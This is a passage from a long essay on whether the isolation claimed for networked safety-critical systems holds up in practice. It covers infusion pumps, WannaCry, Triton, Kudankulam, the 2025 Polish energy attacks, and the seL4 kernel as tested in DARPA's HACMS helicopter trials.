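The German manufacturer B. Braun had a more careful design. Its Infusomat Space pump sits in a dock called the SpaceStation, which holds up to four pumps. A communications module called SpaceCom handles the network connection, and a CAN bus, the type used in cars, links the module to the pumps.

Germany's federal cybersecurity office commissioned ManiMed, a study of networked medical devices that examined SpaceCom among other products (Insinuator (2021)). CISA, the American agency that took over ICS-CERT's work, then published an advisory that described the danger as a compromise of B. Braun's communication devices, without mentioning the pumps (CISA's *B. Braun SpaceCom, Battery Pack SP with Wi-Fi, and Data module compactplus* (2020)).

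Douglas McKee and Philippe Laulheret, of the security firm McAfee, tested whether an intruder could go further. They used a complete pump and dock with software from 2017, after confirming that American hospitals still used that model. They reported in *McAfee Enterprise ATR Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Globally Used B. Braun Infusion Pump* (2021) that full control of SpaceCom did not by itself give an intruder control of the pump, which ran its own operating system and had no network connection. But the pump accepted new settings from SpaceCom without checking who had sent them. The researchers changed a stored setting, and the pump then delivered twice the intended amount while its screen showed the correct dose.

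The pump's designers had protected it well against accidents. It checked that incoming values were within range and used checksums, short numbers calculated from the data, to detect corruption. But a checksum doesn't detect a forged message, because the forger can calculate a new checksum. Unlike Hatch, where the danger was an honest mistake, the pump needed protection against forged messages.

The attack worked only if the intruder was already on the hospital's internal network and the pump was idle, because the pump ignored changes while delivering a drug. Ignoring changes during delivery is a real safeguard, like that of the Jeep brake controller, which did not act on contradictory messages, but every pump is idle at some point. The result falls between the second and third grades of evidence because the product was unmodified but the researchers controlled the network around it.

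McKee and Laulheret also explain how the pump lost its isolation from the network. The CAN bus originally connected only trusted equipment, such as a technician's service computer, and SpaceCom was an optional extra for reporting data. Over about a decade, B. Braun shrank SpaceCom to fit inside a battery pack with Wi-Fi and gave it some of the service computer's capabilities. Each change made the pump more convenient, but together they connected the trusted bus to a wireless network.

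### B. Braun's reply and its arithmetic

The researchers reported their findings in January 2021. B. Braun warned customers in May, and McAfee published in August. The flaws affected SpaceCom and the Wi-Fi battery pack in versions up to U61 in the United States and Canada and up to L81 elsewhere. They also affected two versions of a related data module sold outside those two countries. B. Braun later released repaired software (CISA's *B. Braun Infusomat Space Large Volume Pump (Update A)* (2021)).

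B. Braun's descriptions of the danger varied. Its American advisory said of one flaw that the issues "do not affect the infusion pump at all" (B. Braun, 2021). Its global advisory acknowledged that the flaws could let an attacker change a connected pump's configuration under certain conditions (B. Braun, 2021). B. Braun also said that nobody could alter a therapy already running, which matches the researchers' findings. It told McAfee that the problem concerned "a small number of devices" with older software. McAfee's summary, *Overmedicated* (McKee, Povolny and Laulheret, 2021), called the vulnerable versions "still widely deployed", but neither company gave a figure.

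B. Braun's safety officer set out the company's reasoning in a letter of November 2021, and few makers have published anything as explicit. B. Braun accepted that an attack could kill a patient. It then estimated the likelihood by multiplying three chances:

- 1 in 10 that somebody breaks into the hospital's network
- 1 in 50 that the intruder identifies the vulnerability
- 1 in 10 that the intruder finds a pump that is not running

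That gives 1 in 5,000. The company doubled this to 1 in 2,500 because the research was now public. It used this factor to place the risk in its lowest band, under one case per million per year, and concluded that "actions in the market" would not be proportionate.

The letter gives no data for the three probabilities, and the last two fit an intruder who finds the pumps by accident. An intruder who broke in to attack them would already know about the flaw and could wait for a pump to become idle. Removing those two probabilities raises the estimate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10. The letter omits a better argument, that very few people would want to attack the pumps. Criminals who break into hospitals usually want money, and ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, is an easier way to get it.

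In August 2022 B. Braun's Swiss company wrote to customers about the same advisory (B. Braun, 2022). In April 2023 CISA warned of a new flaw in later versions of the Wi-Fi battery pack. Someone with the right password could use the flaw to take full control of the communications module, where McKee and Laulheret had begun their attack.

### Has anyone been hurt?

No public record documents harm to a patient from an attack on an infusion pump. In 2015 the FDA knew of no injury or intrusion involving the Symbiq, and Hospira said none of its devices had been breached in a clinical setting (Vanian (2015), in *Security researcher claims he can hack into IV drug pumps*). B. Braun had received no complaints by November 2021. The doubled dose occurred in a bench test, with no patient attached to the pump.

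However, a hospital might not recognise such an attack, because pumps also deliver wrong doses when no one has tampered with them. McKee and Laulheret cite a report in the FDA's database of a patient who died after receiving a sedative at four times the intended rate. A deliberate overdose could look like one of these errors, particularly if the pump's display showed the right dose. Attacks are probably absent or very rare, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for aircraft, where investigators examine every serious accident.

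Attacks on hospital networks have disrupted care without reaching any pump. After ransomware struck the University of Vermont's hospitals in October 2020, they turned away 75 percent of their active chemotherapy patients, according to McKee and Laulheret.

### WannaCry and the hospital's own barrier

Hospira had called hospital firewalls the strongest defence. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm attacked many hospital networks at once. It encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded payment, and it spread by itself through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

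That October, the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reported in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that the attack had disrupted at least a third of England's 236 hospital trusts. The worm entered over the internet, including through the NHS's own national network. Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows computers, but the auditors concluded that managing their internet-facing firewalls properly would have protected them anyway.

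The worm also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS's total. Scanners and blood analysers often run an old version of Windows that only the manufacturer can update, so hospitals are commonly told to isolate them from the rest of the network. The infected machines were evidently not isolated well enough to keep out a worm that nobody had aimed at them. The count does not show how many of them hospitals had believed were isolated, so it cannot disprove any particular hospital's claim, but it does undermine manufacturers' general assumption that hospitals will keep intruders away from their devices.

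The disruption is evidence of the strongest grade because it happened during actual operation. Staff cancelled thousands of appointments, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. A government review by William Smart, the health service's chief information officer, recorded no reports of harm to patients.

### What American law now asks

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to makers who ask the FDA to approve a "cyber device", roughly one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, supply updates, and list the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". Like the UN's car regulation, the law requires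 an argument about risk but no particular barrier.

The FDA's guidance, which it revised in June 2025 to explain the law, is more detailed but not binding. The agency counts a device with a USB or serial port as one that "can connect to the internet", even if the maker never intended it to connect. It recommends that a pump verify that an update is authentic before installing it, which would have addressed the problem Rios raised. It also recommends that makers supply diagrams of the whole system and its connections, show how updates travel from the company to the device, and consider whether one attack could harm several patients at once. In its letter, B. Braun did not discuss that last possibility, although its dock holds four pumps.

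The guidance also asks for penetration test reports that state who the testers were, how independent they were, how long they had and what they found. Buyers of cars and airliners can rarely get this information. The FDA receives it for new devices, but hospitals and patients generally do not. The law does not apply to devices approved before it took effect unless the maker changes them enough to require a new review, and hospitals keep pumps for many years.

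In January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned that the Contec CMS8000, an older Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs, contained a fixed internet address belonging to a university with no evident connection to the maker or the hospital. Once online, the monitor could send patient data to that address and accept files that changed its software. CISA called this a backdoor. The security firm Claroty disagreed, noting that the address appeared in the product's manual, and thought careless design more likely than malice.

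The FDA knew of no injuries and told hospitals to unplug the monitor's network cable and switch off its wireless connection. Whichever explanation is right, the monitor communicated with more than its own central station, contrary to what a hospital may have believed. CISA discovered this by examining the monitor's software after the device had been on sale for years.

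## Safety shutdown systems and nuclear plants, 2017 to 2026

Operators can usually make a refinery or a chemical works safe by stopping it, unlike an infusion pump, which has to keep running to do its job. Such plants therefore have an ordinary control system that runs the process and a separate safety shutdown system, called a safety instrumented system, that stops it if it detects a dangerous condition such as excessive pressure. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) explains that the controllers in these safety systems often have several processors, constantly check themselves for faults, and fail in a predictable way.

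The shutdown system is supposed to be independent of the ordinary controls, so that it still works when they fail or an intruder takes them over. Engineers rely on that independence when they calculate risk. Suppose the ordinary controls let a process become dangerous once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails to respond to one such emergency in a thousand. If the two fail independently, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. An intruder who can reach both can make them fail together, so that estimate no longer applies.

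### Triton: how intruders reached the shutdown controllers

In 2017, intruders put malicious software on the safety shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Researchers named the software Triton, and ICS-CERT called its ability to compromise a safety system "a nearly unprecedented feat".

Most of the public account comes from two parties with different interests: Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped respond to the attack and described it at a conference in January 2019, and Schneider Electric, which made the controllers.

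Gutmanis said that the plant "on paper had a secure architecture", according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). A buffer network, or demilitarised zone, stood between the office network and the control network. But its firewall rules were insecure, and the intruders had also compromised the company's remote-access service. They took over the buffer network and moved from there to the control network. Rob Lee, head of the security firm Dragos, said the intruders had been inside the company since 2014.

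Andrew Kling of Schneider said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) that the shutdown system was connected to the buffer network. This let the intruders break into the Windows computer that engineers used to program the controllers.

The one remaining barrier was a key switch on the front of the controller. Engineers turn the key to "program" to change the controller's software, and should then turn it back to "run", which blocks changes. Somebody at the plant had left it in "program". The controller cabinets were also unlocked, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*.

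In one respect, the key switch is a worse design than the landing-gear switch that protects an airliner's avionics, because an engineer has to remember to turn the key, while the aircraft's own weight operates the landing-gear switch. ICS-CERT noted that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so there are many chances to forget. It also found that once Triton was on a controller, the intruders could use it whatever the position of the key. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* later reported flaws in the module that connects these controllers to a network, which an intruder could exploit even with the key at "run". The switch would probably have stopped Triton in 2017, but a plant can't claim that turning the key isolates the controller.

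### Two shutdowns and a dispute about blame

The first shutdown, on a Saturday evening in June 2017 when few staff were at the plant, affected one controller. Investigators looked for mechanical and engineering faults but not for an intruder, and concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned (CyberScoop). In August six controllers shut down, and the investigation that followed found the malware. Each outage lasted about a week.

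Gutmanis blamed Schneider for missing the attack in June, which gave the intruders two more months. He said the company had taken logs from the machine and treated the problem as mechanical. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the customer had removed the processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory, and that cutting their power had erased the memory that might have held evidence. If so, the laboratory could not have found Triton. Somebody could still have checked the plant's network, but Schneider says the customer did not suspect an intrusion then.

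The security firm FireEye, which led the customer's investigation, had "moderate confidence" that the intruders were developing a way to cause physical damage and shut the plant down by accident (Security Affairs). Kling said that the controllers had detected a mistake in the malware, and that probably nobody would have noticed it without the shutdown. Gutmanis said that the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

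Schneider emphasised that its product had worked as designed and that nobody was harmed. The controllers did stop the plant safely, but they were reacting to a bug in Triton, and a better-written version might not have triggered a shutdown. Peter Martin, a Schneider vice president, warned the industry not to conclude from the safe shutdown that there was no problem.

ICS-CERT noted that disabling a safety system does not by itself cause an accident, because the ordinary controls keep the process running normally. The danger comes when someone interferes with both the safety system and the ordinary controls. According to Control Engineering, the intruders had also breached the plant's ordinary control system, which came from another manufacturer. They had therefore reached two systems that were supposed to fail independently.

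Schneider at first believed that Triton had not used any flaw in its product, but later told customers that the malware had used one in some older versions, as SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices* reported. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) lists two flaws, which the company and the US government found together. Schneider maintained that the attack would still have failed if the customer had followed its instructions. That is probably true, but it assumes a well-run plant, and people living near a real one need to know how the controller's key switch is actually set.

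In 2021 an American grand jury charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, over the attack. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to disable the safety systems while making them appear normal, and that it caused both shutdowns (U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). No court has tested these allegations.

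The evidence that the plant's isolation failed is of the strongest grade because a working plant stopped twice. The loose firewall rules make this a misused permitted channel. It was also an undeclared connection if the plant's drawings left out the link between the buffer network and the shutdown system, but neither Gutmanis nor Schneider said whether they did. Phil Neray, of the security firm CyberX, thought the main lesson was that neither the office IT staff nor the plant engineers were clearly responsible for checking that the protections worked. Davis-Besse had a similar gap between its IT staff and its engineers.

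### Kudankulam: a denial that lasted one day

In late October 2019 Pukhraj Singh, a security specialist who had worked for an Indian intelligence agency, wrote on Twitter that intruders had gained high-level access at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear power plant. On 29 October R. Ramdoss, a plant official, replied that the control systems of Indian nuclear plants were "standalone and not connected to outside cyber network and Internet" and that an attack on the control system "is not possible" (Business Standard's *Rumour of cyber attacks on Kudankulam nuclear unit baseless*).

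The next day the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, which runs the plant, confirmed that there had been malware in its system. India's national computer emergency team had told the corporation about the malware eight weeks earlier, on 4 September. The infected computer belonged to a user on the plant's internet-connected administrative network, which the corporation described as "isolated from the critical internal network" (Rediff (2019)).

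Ramdoss's first statement was about the control system, and nothing published since has contradicted what he said about whether that system was connected. Many people read the statement as a denial that anything had happened, and in that sense it was false. Singh told The Quint (*Kudankulam Cyber Attack Did Happen, Says NPCIL A Day After Denial*) that he had meant the administrative network, and that a breach there did not necessarily affect the reactor controls. He had been less careful in his tweet, where he also wrote that "extremely mission-critical targets were hit".

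An office computer can be infected even when the reactor controls are completely isolated. Investigators would also find such an infection early on if the controls were not isolated, so how far this finding supports a claim of isolation depends on how thoroughly anyone looked.

The government told parliament on 20 November that the infection had not gone beyond the administrative network (Department of Atomic Energy's *Cyber Attack on KKNPP* (2019)). The investigators came from the national emergency team and the department's own security group, and the department oversees the company that runs the plant. Its answers to parliament do not describe what the investigators examined. Eight days later, Department of Atomic Energy's *Cyber Attack on Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* (2019) argued that the control system was not connected to any external network "and thus was not affected". The NRC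 had similarly used the claim that Browns Ferry's systems were isolated as evidence that the isolation had held. The investigation is better evidence than this argument because the investigators at least looked for the malware.

On 4 November the plant went further and called its critical systems "air-gapped and impossible to hack" (Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019)). But people can carry data across an air gap, so an air-gapped system is not necessarily impossible to hack. The department seems to have understood this danger, because it later restricted removable media on its administrative networks.

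In 2026 a ransomware group posted nearly 19,000 files about the Kudankulam nuclear plant, which it said came from Reliance Group, a contractor. Reliance confirmed a partial breach of a server hosted by another company. The files include what appear to be blueprints of ventilation and cooling systems for two reactors still under construction, but they do not seem to concern the reactors' core systems, according to The Straits Times' *Files relating to India’s largest nuclear power plant Kudankulam exposed* (2026). Reuters reviewed the files but could not confirm that they were genuine. The leak does not show that anyone reached a control system, but outsiders may now know more about parts of the plant than the government has told the public about the plant's isolation.

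### Claims that an inspector can check

Wolf Creek, a nuclear operator in Kansas, had a comparable intrusion. Prosecutors allege that Russian intelligence officers broke into its business network between 2014 and 2017. The Justice Department said the computers on that network were not directly connected to industrial control equipment. Outsiders can assess that statement a little better than the Indian one, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published what it expects of plant networks.

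A 2009 rule requires American nuclear operators to protect the computers that support safety, security and emergency preparedness, and to submit a plan for approval by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, first issued in 2010, describes one acceptable arrangement, which divides a site's networks into five levels and puts the safety and security systems at the highest. Data may flow outwards from the top two levels but not inwards, and operators can enforce this with one-way links. The guide has separate controls for laptops and removable media.

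The 2009 rule also addresses part of the argument over the display panel at Davis-Besse. A plant operator could hardly exclude such a panel from the rule now, because staff would use it in an emergency.

Other industrial plants often follow IEC 62443, a family of international standards. The plant's owner groups equipment with the same security needs into zones and identifies the channels that connect them, called conduits. Safety equipment should have its own zone. If the owner cannot separate it from other equipment, everything in the shared zone counts as safety equipment. The owner also sets a target security level for each zone and conduit, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

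With this method, an owner can replace "the shutdown system is isolated" with a statement such as "the shutdown zone has one conduit, which carries readings to the control room and nothing else". An inspector could disprove that statement by finding a second cable or a command travelling the other way. Even expert advice still uses the vaguer wording. After Triton, Schneider told customers to put safety systems on "isolated networks using zones and conduits", although a conduit is by definition a connection.

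Gary Williams of Schneider said that following the controller's manual and IEC 62443 would have prevented the attack. But the Saudi plant already had a secure design on paper, so a list of zones and conduits would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the actual firewall rules and connections. Eric Cosman, who co-chaired the committee behind the standards, acknowledged that plant staff don't have time to read 1,000 pages and pointed them to shorter guides and case studies.

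### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published unusually detailed reports on what had failed.

Many of the wind and solar farms had divided their networks into segments, but at each site a single device served as both the firewall and the entrance for remote access from the internet. The intruders gained administrator control of that device and could then reach every segment. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) adds that even if no existing account had allowed this, they could have changed the device's settings to permit it. The second chip in the Jeep's radio was also a gateway that attackers could alter.

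The intruders damaged the equipment that grid companies use to monitor and control the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. In two cases the intruders also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the affected equipment. These relays protect a substation roughly as a shutdown system protects a refinery, yet the intruders could reach them over the same network as the ordinary controls. CERT Polska noted that the relays would not have had the weakness if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. Schneider had said much the same of its controllers.

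Security software stopped most of the intended data destruction at the larger heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers. The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, lost a steam turbine and its water treatment system. Its operators responded quickly, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

Investigators took more than three months to work out how the intruders had reached the smaller plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) concludes that the intruders came from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the local grid company managed and used to communicate with equipment at both sites. The network was separate from the internet, but its configuration let any device on it contact any other. A controller at the heating plant was connected both to this network and to the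 plant's own control systems.

To protect its own systems, the grid company required the wind farm's controller to communicate with them only through a narrow serial link, and the wind farm complied. But the company had set no requirements for access to the settings of the router that connected the farm to the mobile network, and the intruders used that router to reach the other sites.

The assumption that a "private" network connected the heating plant only to the grid company was false, though CERT Polska does not quote anyone at the plant as claiming to be isolated. A drawing of the plant could have shown that link accurately and still left out the wind farm at the other end, which makes this an undeclared connection. The intruders bypassed the plant's own firewall and, once inside, tried and failed to take it over.

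The disruption is certain, but investigators had to reconstruct the intruders' route. The intruders wrecked the controller through which they had entered, and investigators could recover nothing from it. They relied on logs from the mobile operator, the plant and the wind farm's router, and CERT Polska describes some steps only as most likely. The intruders' identity is also uncertain. CERT Polska's evidence points to the Russian group that American prosecutors blamed for Wolf Creek, while some security firms suspect a different Russian group (Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*).

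The heating plant's staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day, and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. Otherwise, the shutdown might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake, as the first Triton shutdown was recorded as a malfunction. Maintenance records may list other isolation failures as mistakes or malfunctions.

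CERT Polska surveyed organisations with similar private networks and found the same configuration was common in Poland. It believes the configuration is also widespread abroad. It advises plants to treat such a network as untrusted, and to trust it no more than the internet if they can neither control its configuration nor verify its security. It also recommends including these networks in penetration tests.

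## Separations that held up when tested, 2009 to 2026

Most of the barriers in the previous sections failed, or nobody published a serious test of them. One exception is a small program that keeps other programs apart. Engineers have mathematically proved that it does so under stated assumptions, and professional attackers failed to get past it on a real helicopter. One-way links are the other strong candidate, because they rely on the absence of hardware for sending data back rather than on a proof.

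### Separate boxes inside one computer

The program descends from an idea that John Rushby, then at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, set out in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981). A kernel, the core of an operating system, has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else. Designers of secure systems at the time wanted the kernel to enforce one security policy on the whole computer, but they kept needing exceptions. A program that queued documents for printing, for example, had to read everyone's files, and the policy then forbade it to delete some of them after printing. Designers exempted such programs and then had to show that each one was safe.

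Rushby started instead from physically separate machines. If every component had its own box, connected by a few cables, anyone could see which components could communicate. He proposed a *separation kernel*, which reproduces that arrangement inside a single computer. It keeps programs apart, carries messages along the channels the designer chose, and does nothing else. A program running on it should be unable to tell whether it shares the machine or has one to itself.

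The difficult part is proving that no channels exist besides the permitted ones. Rushby's method "cuts" the permitted channels on paper by giving the sender and the receiver separate copies of the memory they would normally share. A proof that the two programs are then completely isolated shows that the permitted channels were the only ones.

Suppose two programs, Red and Black, share a machine. The proof must show that an instruction from Red changes nothing visible to Black, and that what is visible to Red afterwards depends only on what was visible to Red before. Further conditions cover devices such as disks and keyboards.

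A British military laboratory in Malvern already had a working separation kernel that occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. To keep it small, its designers limited it to a fixed set of programs, each in its own fixed part of memory, and banned direct memory access, which lets a device write to memory without passing through the processor's protections. They also let each program keep the processor until the program released it, so a faulty program could stop all the others by never releasing it. Rushby considered this a matter of reliability, not security, which was reasonable for the encryption equipment he had in mind but not for an aircraft.

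### What the seL4 proof covers

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first complete proof of this kind for a general-purpose kernel. Their kernel, seL4, is more flexible than Rushby's, but engineers can configure it as a separation kernel. It had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step.

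The 2009 proof shows that the kernel's C code always behaves as its formal specification requires. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. Unlike any test, the proof covers every possible behaviour of the programs running on the kernel, including malicious ones.

Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic might say they had only shown that the code had the same bugs as the specification. They had also not yet connected this proof to their separate work on access control, so they had not fully proved isolation in 2009. Later proofs added *integrity* (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and *confidentiality* (a program cannot learn data without authorisation). NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the team worked, presented the confidentiality result. The proofs apply to particular processors,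 and Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, announced only in August 2026 that it had completed the set for 64-bit Arm chips.

The remaining assumptions are public. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these among others:

- The hardware works correctly.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
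- Devices with direct memory access do not overwrite the kernel.

Isolation also depends on how seL4 is configured. If an engineer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow them to use it. NICTA's confidentiality proof required direct memory access to be off and the channels between programs to be fixed. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists multicore verification as still in progress, and most new processors are multicore. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the proofs cover the version of seL4 in the product.

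According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. The Foundation exists to promote seL4, but the code has been public since 2014, so a critic who found a defect could easily publish it. The same page reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. In 2026, after auditing the parts that the proofs do not cover, the developers released version 17.0.0, which fixed security problems, including several that the AI company Anthropic had reported (the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*).

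By comparison, AI agents from OpenAI found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel in one scan and wrote a working attack for each that gave full control of the machine, Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. Linux is vastly larger and does far more, which makes the comparison unfair but is also the argument for relying on a small kernel to keep programs apart.

### The helicopter

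DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme used two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots.

DARPA hired professional attackers and first had them attack the original software. They took over the quadcopter in flight. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers broke into the Little Bird within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the Little Bird was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

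Each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into compartments. One held critical software, such as the code that checked commands from the ground. Another held the camera software and an ordinary copy of Linux, which the researchers assumed an intruder could take over.

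*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests that followed. The attackers had the source code and all the design documents, and they attended design meetings (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). They first spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, and failed. In the next phase they had another six weeks with both aircraft, and DARPA gave them administrator control of the Linux compartment, so they could run any code there. They destroyed the quadcopter's camera software while it was flying, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight of either aircraft.

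In February 2017 the Little Bird flew under attack with a safety pilot on board, who did not touch the controls. Attacks from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacking conference DEF CON and invited people to attack it. Their attacks also failed, according to Gernot (2021), one of seL4's developers, although an open challenge is weaker evidence than six weeks of professional work.

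This is better evidence than a maker's assurance that its own engineers could not break in. The same attackers had easily beaten the original software, so their later failure was probably not due to a lack of skill. DARPA also handed them the camera compartment, which ensured that they tested the barrier behind it. Some of the car researchers never reached the equivalent barrier in cars.

### What the trial left out

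HACMS excluded attacks on the hardware and, in its main tests, attacks that needed physical access to the aircraft. The researchers did not claim to prevent radio jamming, because nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link. They also assumed that an authorised user could give any order, including one that would crash the aircraft. Someone who stole that user's credentials could do the same, and Cofer and colleagues wrote that there was no straightforward remedy.

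The Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had no such proof. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach that computer only through the mission computer. The whole helicopter's safety therefore depended on the mission computer, and the argument connecting the seL4 proofs to that safety was partly informal. In their final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the attackers praised the aircraft for resisting "most forms of attack".

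The published accounts come from people who built, managed or paid for the project. The researchers also rewrote much of the software in a language that prevents common memory errors and made the aircraft reject commands without proper authentication. Either change, or seL4 itself, could explain why the radio attacks failed. The test inside the camera compartment is better evidence about seL4, because the attackers had already got past the other defences.

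The camera compartment still had to send data to the critical software. seL4 can ensure that the data travels only through the permitted channel, but not that it is true, so the critical software had to check it. A separation kernel can rule out undeclared connections between programs on one computer and stop an intruder from altering the barrier, but it can't prevent misuse of a permitted channel, which is how messages got past BMW's gateway.

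### One-way links and the way back

A one-way link usually has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so an intruder there cannot send anything back, whatever software they load. Unlike a firewall, the link has no rules that its owner could misconfigure to let data flow backwards.

Ordinary network software, however, relies on replies. A computer sending a file waits for the other end to confirm that each part has arrived, and stops if no confirmation comes. One-way links therefore need a computer on each side to act as the other end of the connection. Because no confirmation can come back across the link, the sender may have to send everything more than once.

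The one-way links in nuclear plants and airliners let data out of the protected network. At Hatch, an outbound one-way link would have let the office computer read the control system's data but not reset it. Military networks that hold secrets often need links in the opposite direction, which keep information from leaking out but can still let a harmful file in.

The link is safe because it carries data only out of the plant, but this also makes it inconvenient. An engineer at home can see from the readings that a valve is in the wrong position but cannot move it, and a supplier cannot send an update. Staff may then carry updates in by hand, as Byres argued in the dispute over air gaps, or install a second connection for maintenance. If the second connection is a one-way link into the plant, the plant has a two-way connection, though probably a narrower one that is easier to inspect. The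 plant may therefore be exposed through these other routes even if the original link works as intended.

Rushby described an early version of this problem in software. The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly secret computer system and a less secret one. It ran on a kernel that allowed data to travel only towards the more secret system. But users also needed to send messages the other way once a security officer had approved them, so the designers added special programs to bypass that rule. Verifying those programs took "far more resources than originally planned", according to a review that Rushby quotes.

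### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers published two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected most of the world's computers. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the processor's fast temporary memory. Another program can sometimes detect those traces by timing its own operations, and so infer data it has no permission to read. Meltdown allowed an ordinary program to read the operating system's memory, while Spectre allowed it to make another program leak its own memory.

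Neither flaw contradicts the seL4 proofs. NICTA had said in 2013 that its confidentiality proof did not cover leaks through timing, and the seL4 Foundation says that its hardware model does not capture every way information can travel. The theorem was still correct after January 2018, but the broader claim that seL4 cannot leak secrets was false on the affected processors.

Researchers can also state an assumption without knowing how likely it is to fail. *Verified seL4 on Secure RISC-V Processors* (2020), a set of slides by seL4 researchers, describes timing leaks as a "known unknown" for decades, but speculative execution as an "unknown unknown" until recently. The researchers had been right to exclude timing leaks, but they hadn't known how bad the leaks could be.

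Spectre and Meltdown let a program read data but not change it, so they did not affect the integrity proof. They could still compromise control of the helicopter's flight, which is the main concern. The mission computer holds the secret keys it uses to check that commands are genuine, and anyone who learned those keys could send their own commands. This concern remains theoretical, as DARPA wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet hacked the system.

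A remedy is being developed. Sison (2026) explains in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that even reading memory changes the processor's hidden state, so the kernel has to stop one program from observing the changes another has made. The kernel needs hardware support to do this. Work on the proof was still under way at the seL4 Summit (2026) in September.

### Why these barriers held, and what they cost

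seL4 and one-way links work very differently, but in both cases the part that has to be right is small enough for someone to examine all of it. Their makers can also state the claim precisely enough for an inspector to refute it, for example that the camera software cannot write to a certain area of memory, or that no data travels back along the fibre. "Isolated from critical systems", Boeing's phrase for the 787's entertainment network, gives an inspector much less to work with.

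Published assumptions also help by showing people where to look. The 2026 audit of seL4 concentrated on the code outside the proofs and found problems there. The HACMS attackers were useful because a hostile team with the source code and six weeks might find mistakes that a proof cannot, such as an engineer misunderstanding the hardware or connecting the wrong compartments. These cases do not establish how often such barriers hold in general, because seL4 is exceptionally well engineered and DARPA chose it for that reason.

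Klein and colleagues put the design and construction of seL4 at 2.2 person-years and the proof at about 20, of which about nine went into tools and methods that others could reuse. They expected that building and verifying a similar kernel would take eight person-years, about twice the estimated effort of building one without a proof. Earlier use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

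Changing a verified kernel also costs money. One small feature took a day to write and less than a week to re-verify, but re-verifying a set of larger ones took up to two person-years. Owners of such kernels therefore have a strong reason to refuse new features, whereas carmakers want gateways they can change overnight.

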